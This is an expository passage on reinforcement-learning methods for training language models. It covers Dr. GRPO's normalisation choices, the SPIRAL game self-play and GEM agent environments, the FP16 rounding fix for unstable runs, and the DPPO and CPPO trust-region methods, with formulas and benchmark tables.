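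Dividing by the standard deviation creates a difficulty bias. With one right answer out of eight, the standard deviation is √(1/8 × 7/8) = 0.331, so GRPO multiplies the differences from the mean by 1/0.331 = 3.02. With four right answers, the factor is 2.0. Relative to Dr. GRPO, GRPO therefore gives very hard questions, and very easy ones with seven right answers, about 1.5 times the weight of a half-solved question.

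Whether this counts as a bias depends on the goal. Let p be the model's chance of answering a question correctly. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) builds on an earlier result that, for large groups and ignoring the clip, GRPO maximises 2·arcsin(√p), while Dr. GRPO maximises p itself. The slope of 2·arcsin(√p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 3.02 at p = 1/8 and 2.0 at p = 1/2, the same factors as above. GRPO is therefore biased if the goal is to raise average accuracy, but someone who cares more about progress on very hard questions could defend its weighting.

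### Accuracy and length

The team compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with a right-or-wrong reward. Accuracy on the five benchmarks was similar. Answers grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, and its wrong answers on the benchmarks were much shorter than GRPO's.

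A comparison on Llama with extra maths pretraining showed the same pattern. GRPO raised both accuracy and response length, which could look like long reasoning emerging, while Dr. GRPO removed much of the growth in length. Liu and colleagues thus showed that Dr. GRPO reached about the same accuracy with fewer tokens. Because Dr. GRPO drops both divisions at once, the comparison does not show how much removing each one contributed.

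### Later tests and criticism

Other researchers soon adopted the change, sometimes only in part. *MiGrATe* (2025), on training a model while it works on a problem, follows Dr. GRPO in dropping the standard deviation, but handles length with the rule from DAPO, another GRPO variant from March 2025, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group. By November 2026, a practical guide, *What Broke & Why*, presented Dr. GRPO as one of three standard repairs to GRPO. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a project that trains agents to operate computers, also left out the standard deviation, in runs on up to 512 GPUs, because its developers argued that dividing by it amplifies noise when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

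The evidence mostly supports Liu and colleagues' account of the length bias. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base gave longer wrong answers than right ones when trained with GRPO's averaging, as they had predicted, although they had also noted that hard questions tend to produce both longer answers and more mistakes. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its experiments on learning from right and wrong answers, this time using the unbiased version of GRPO, and found the same performance trends.

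*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) argues that giving every token equal weight also introduces a bias, because wrong answers carry more total weight than right ones if they are longer on average. The paper criticizes DAPO's rule, but the criticism should also apply to Dr. GRPO, which weights tokens within a group in the same proportions. However, Liu and colleagues used "bias" to mean a departure from the gradient of average reward, and that gradient does give long answers more total weight.

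*Tricks or Traps?* (Zihe Liu, Jiashun Liu and colleagues, 2025), an Alibaba-led study, found that the best averaging method depended on the model. DAPO's rule, which weights tokens equally, helped base models, while already post-trained models usually did better with GRPO's averaging.

The same team tested the effect of dividing by the standard deviation by removing that step from a version that normalises rewards over the whole batch of questions. This made training more stable and improved accuracy on easy questions, where nearly all the answers soon earned the same reward, but made little difference on hard ones. They got their best results by subtracting each group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which avoids giving extra weight to individual questions.

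Two other papers give reasons to drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in a question's update grows as the variance of its rewards shrinks. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studies predictions of uncertain events, where a well-calibrated model assigns a 70% probability to events that happen 70% of the time. It found that GRPO made models overconfident and that removing the division kept their predictions well calibrated.

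Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation of a question's rewards as a way of choosing the step size. A large step can overshoot when the gradient changes quickly as the weights change. They proved that this is less of a danger on questions whose rewards vary little, so training can safely take the larger steps that the division produces there. One of their proofs assumes that learning one question does not interfere with learning another, but they measured this and found that it becomes less true as training goes on.

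Ge and colleagues kept the mean subtraction and changed only the scaling, so their experiments are directly relevant to this half of Dr. GRPO. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, GRPO's scaling led by about 3 percentage points on easy questions and 7 on hard ones after 300 steps, but the lead then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model on a training set it had largely solved, the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. GRPO's scaling led again on harder training questions, but they ran that test only once.

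*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as a trade-off that reduces bias but makes the gradient noisier overall. In practice, the effect on accuracy is often too small to measure. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter model reported in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. The gap was no larger than the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs.

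The largest comparison is in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues at Meta and several universities. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study which design choices matter as training grows. On an 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO's normalisation, normalisation over the whole batch and Dr. GRPO's version without any all performed similarly. The loss function and the numerical precision of the model's final layer mattered more. For their final recipe, they chose batch normalisation, which was marginally better.

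## Reasoning, agents and training stability after Dr. GRPO

Dr. GRPO corrected how a model learns from a single reward at the end of a single answer. From May 2025, Liu and his co-authors worked on tasks with many steps and on training runs that collapse partway through. Other people led most of the resulting papers.

Three shorter papers from 2025 changed the reward. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) rewarded a model's reasoning by the probability the model then gave to the reference answer. This extends R1-Zero-like training to subjects where no program can check answers. Liu was the second of three equal first authors. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025), with Liu as second author, cut the reasoning off at several lengths and rewarded the answer the model could give at each. The resulting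 models beat those trained with GRPO at every length. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu et al., 2025) trained a model to write answers that would earn a given comment, then asked it for answers that would earn praise. Liu is listed second on this paper, but Renjie Luo and Tianyu Pang were equal leads.

### Learning to reason by playing games

*SPIRAL* (Bo Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on games because the rules determine who won, whereas maths training needs people to collect questions with known answers. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. Zichen Liu is third of the four equal first authors, who rolled dice to decide their order. The paper appeared in June 2025 and later at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

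The games are zero-sum. A single model plays both sides, so its opponent improves as it does. The model writes out its reasoning before each move. At the end of the game, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, or both get 0 for a draw.

The two sides are not always equal, however. In tic-tac-toe the first player has an advantage, and a model should not get credit for going first. The team kept a separate running average b of the rewards for each role in each game, and measured each result R against it:

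b ← αb + (1 − α)R, A = R − b

The number α sets how slowly the average changes, and A is the advantage. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. A win then has an advantage of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without these separate averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. Its average score on general reasoning tests ended at 40% without them and 47% with them.

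To see whether the skills carried over, the team tested the models on six maths benchmarks and two sets of science and general-knowledge questions. They also trained models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives the average over all eight tests.

| Starting model | Before training | Imitating games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
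| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the six maths tests rose from 32.4 to 42.9, although its training included no maths problems. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the eight-test average to 43.4, so the other two games added little.

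The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models with earlier post-training gained 2.0 and 1.4. As in the R1-Zero study, RL may have partly recovered ability the base models already had. The gains still depended on the opponent. Training against one that moved at random failed, and training against a fixed one, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, gave smaller gains than self-play. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5% as it learned to exploit patterns in Gemini's play, while its win rate in self-play stayed near 50%.

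Bo Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to look for reasoning habits common to games and maths. Late in training, the model went through the possible cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions, probably because fewer maths problems need it.

### GEM and credit for each turn

SPIRAL credits all of a player's turns equally, based on the game's final result, so a bad move in a won game still earns credit. This matters more in longer tasks, such as an agent writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. Research on such agents also lacked shared tests, because each group tended to build its own tasks.

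*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems. Zichen Liu is listed first of 19 authors, but he is one of four equal first authors, who are listed in random order. GEM, which also appeared at ICLR 2026, is modelled on OpenAI's Gym, a 2016 library that gave RL researchers a standard way to connect agents to tasks. One command starts a task, and another sends the agent's action and returns the reward and what the agent sees next. Researchers can try the same algorithm on a new task without rebuilding the training system.

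GEM's tasks cover maths, geometry with images, programming, text games, general questions, logic puzzles and work in a computer terminal, and some run for more than 100 turns. Agents can use Python, a search engine or outside services. Like EnvPool, GEM runs many copies of a task in parallel. It works with five training frameworks, including Oat.

GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, which does not fit multi-turn tasks well. Scoring each turn separately would require sampling several continuations from every turn, and eight continuations at each of five turns would produce 8⁵ = 32,768 conversations. Researchers usually treat the whole conversation as one action instead, which gives every turn the same advantage.

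The team instead went back to REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm from 1992, and treated each response as one action. The return of turn t adds up the rewards from that turn on:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Their addition, Return Batch Normalization (ReBN), subtracts the mean return of all turns in the batch and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the rewards over three turns are 0, 1 and 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The returns are 0.9, 1 and 0, so the last turn gets less credit than the two that led to the reward. GRPO would give all three the same credit. ReBN restores the division by the standard deviation that Dr. GRPO had removed, but uses one value for the whole batch.

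Liu and colleagues compared the algorithms in eight environments, using a version of GRPO without its length bias. GRPO did well on the three single-turn tasks but fell behind on number guessing and Sudoku, which give rewards along the way. PPO earned the most on the hardest Sudoku task but did badly at Minesweeper, which the team took as a sign that PPO's second network is hard to train reliably. ReBN matched or beat GRPO and PPO in every environment and clearly improved on plain REINFORCE.

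The discount γ also encourages the agent to finish quickly. In the guessing game, the agent looks for a number from 1 to 50 and learns after each guess whether to go higher or lower. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the sixth guess is worth 0.59 at the start, and the same reward on the tenth is worth 0.39. With γ = 1, as in the usual form of GRPO, both are worth 1. Agents trained with smaller values of γ took fewer turns and converged on binary search, which halves the range each time and never needs more than six guesses.

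In another experiment, access to Python barely helped Qwen3-4B-Base before RL, raising its average on five maths tests from 35.3 to 36.2. After RL, the model averaged 41.4 without Python and 49.8 with it. The team found that small differences in grading code changed such scores considerably, so these can be compared only with each other.

### Rounding errors and collapsing runs

RL training for language models often improves at first and then becomes unstable. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (October 2025), Penghui Qi, Liu and colleagues traced much of this instability to rounding. Qi led the project, and Liu and Xiangxin Zhou were the other core contributors.

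Like Oat, most RL systems use one program to generate answers and another to calculate the updates. Both use the same weights but give slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. The first program produces an answer token by token, while the second processes the finished answer all at once, so they do the same sums in different orders and round at different points.

Both programs usually store numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range but has only 7 bits for precision. The older FP16 format has a smaller range and 10 bits for precision. The next representable number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16.

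Suppose the programs add 1, 0.003 and 0.003. In BF16, a program that starts with 1 + 0.003 rounds the result to 1, and rounds to 1 again after adding the second 0.003. A program that starts with 0.003 + 0.003 gets 0.006, and adding 1 then rounds up to 1.0078. In FP16, both orders give 1.0059.

These differences build up over an answer. Qi and colleagues measured a gap about 24 times smaller for whole answers with FP16. The gap distorts training because one policy generates the answers while the update assumes another. It also means training improves a slightly different policy from the one people will use.

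To test stability, the team kept 1,460 maths questions that a small DeepSeek model answered correctly 20% to 80% of the time. A model trained with a sound algorithm should eventually answer nearly all of them correctly. With BF16, accuracy under Dr. GRPO peaked at 84% in Oat and 73% in VeRL, another training framework, and then collapsed. Reweighting each token to correct for the mismatch only delayed the collapse. Reweighting whole answers prevented it, but the model learned slowly and its accuracy peaked at 95%.

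With FP16, a basic policy gradient reached 99%. It also scored 39% on AIME 2024, compared with 34% for the best BF16 method. The choice of algorithm hardly mattered with FP16, and even GRPO and Dr. GRPO performed about the same.

Another test supports the rounding explanation. BF16 training also became stable when the team generated answers in 32-bit precision, but generation took nearly three times as long. FP16 helped with other models too. On a Llama-based model, BF16 training became unstable after about 150 steps, while FP16 training remained stable.

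FP16 cannot store numbers above about 65,500, and very small gradients can round to zero. The usual remedy is to multiply the loss by a large number before calculating the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same number. Qi and colleagues acknowledged that the limited range might still cause problems in extremely large models.

### Limiting changes to rare and common tokens

Even with perfect arithmetic, the policy moves away from its data whenever the trainer makes several updates on the same batch of answers. PPO and GRPO limit this movement by clipping each token's probability ratio. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the ratio is the wrong thing to limit, using an example like this:

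| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| Common | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

With a typical clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, PPO blocks further increases in the rare token's probability but not further decreases in the common token's, even though the common token's probability has changed 19 times as much. PPO therefore learns slowly about rare tokens and can allow damaging changes to common ones.

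The team's replacement, DPPO, limits the change in the probabilities themselves. The exact measure, total variation, is half the sum of the changes over every token in the vocabulary, which takes too much memory to calculate at each step. The simplest version of DPPO looks only at the token the model chose:

D = |old probability − new probability|

If D is above a threshold, DPPO blocks any update that would increase the change. With a threshold of 0.15, it would let the rare token's probability keep rising but stop the common token's probability from falling further. A version that also tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

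On the test from the FP16 paper, DPPO was stable and reached nearly perfect scores, while policy gradients without any limit collapsed. The FP16 paper had found such a limit unnecessary, but its policy gradient reweighted whole answers, while the ones that collapsed reweighted each token. The team traced the collapse to at most 0.5% of updates, in which the model had lowered the probability of a token in a poorly scoring answer by more than 0.5. Blocking only those updates kept training stable.

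DPPO also learned faster than GRPO in larger runs. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parts for each token, DPPO beat the competing methods even when they used an extra technique to keep the choice of parts the same in the two programs.

Qi and Zhou contributed equally to this February 2026 paper, which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. Liu is third author, with NUS as his only listed affiliation, whereas the FP16 paper also listed Sea AI Lab. This difference is not enough to establish that he left the lab. The paper is his latest confirmed publication. A June 2026 copy of his Hugging Face profile lists nothing after GEM, but it omits the FP16 and DPPO papers, so it may be missing later work too.

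In June 2026, a team at the Chinese company Tencent built on DPPO. The team included Xiangxin Zhou, who had co-led DPPO, but not Liu. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change early in an answer affects every later token, while a change at the end affects almost nothing. Its method, CPPO, starts with DPPO's threshold and loosens it by up to 25% towards the end of the answer. It also tightens the limit when earlier tokens have changed a lot.

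The team compared the methods on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. Each score is a method's best average within the same number of training steps. CISPO, a rival method, caps each token's weight but never blocks an update.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.91 | 8.89 | 23.96 | 38.19 |
| CISPO | 28.82 | 11.87 | 29.58 | collapsed |
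| DPPO | 28.19 | 10.90 | 28.89 | 49.23 |
| CPPO | 31.88 | 12.78 | 31.11 | 54.79 |

DPPO beat GRPO on all four models, by 11 points on the largest but only 0.3 on Qwen3-1.7B. CISPO scored slightly higher than DPPO on the three smaller models, so the main reason to prefer DPPO to CISPO is its stability on the largest. Mao and colleagues gave CPPO and DPPO the same measure of change and the same base threshold, so CPPO's lead probably comes from its new limits. Scores fell when they shuffled the thresholds across positions in the answer, as expected from their argument about early tokens.
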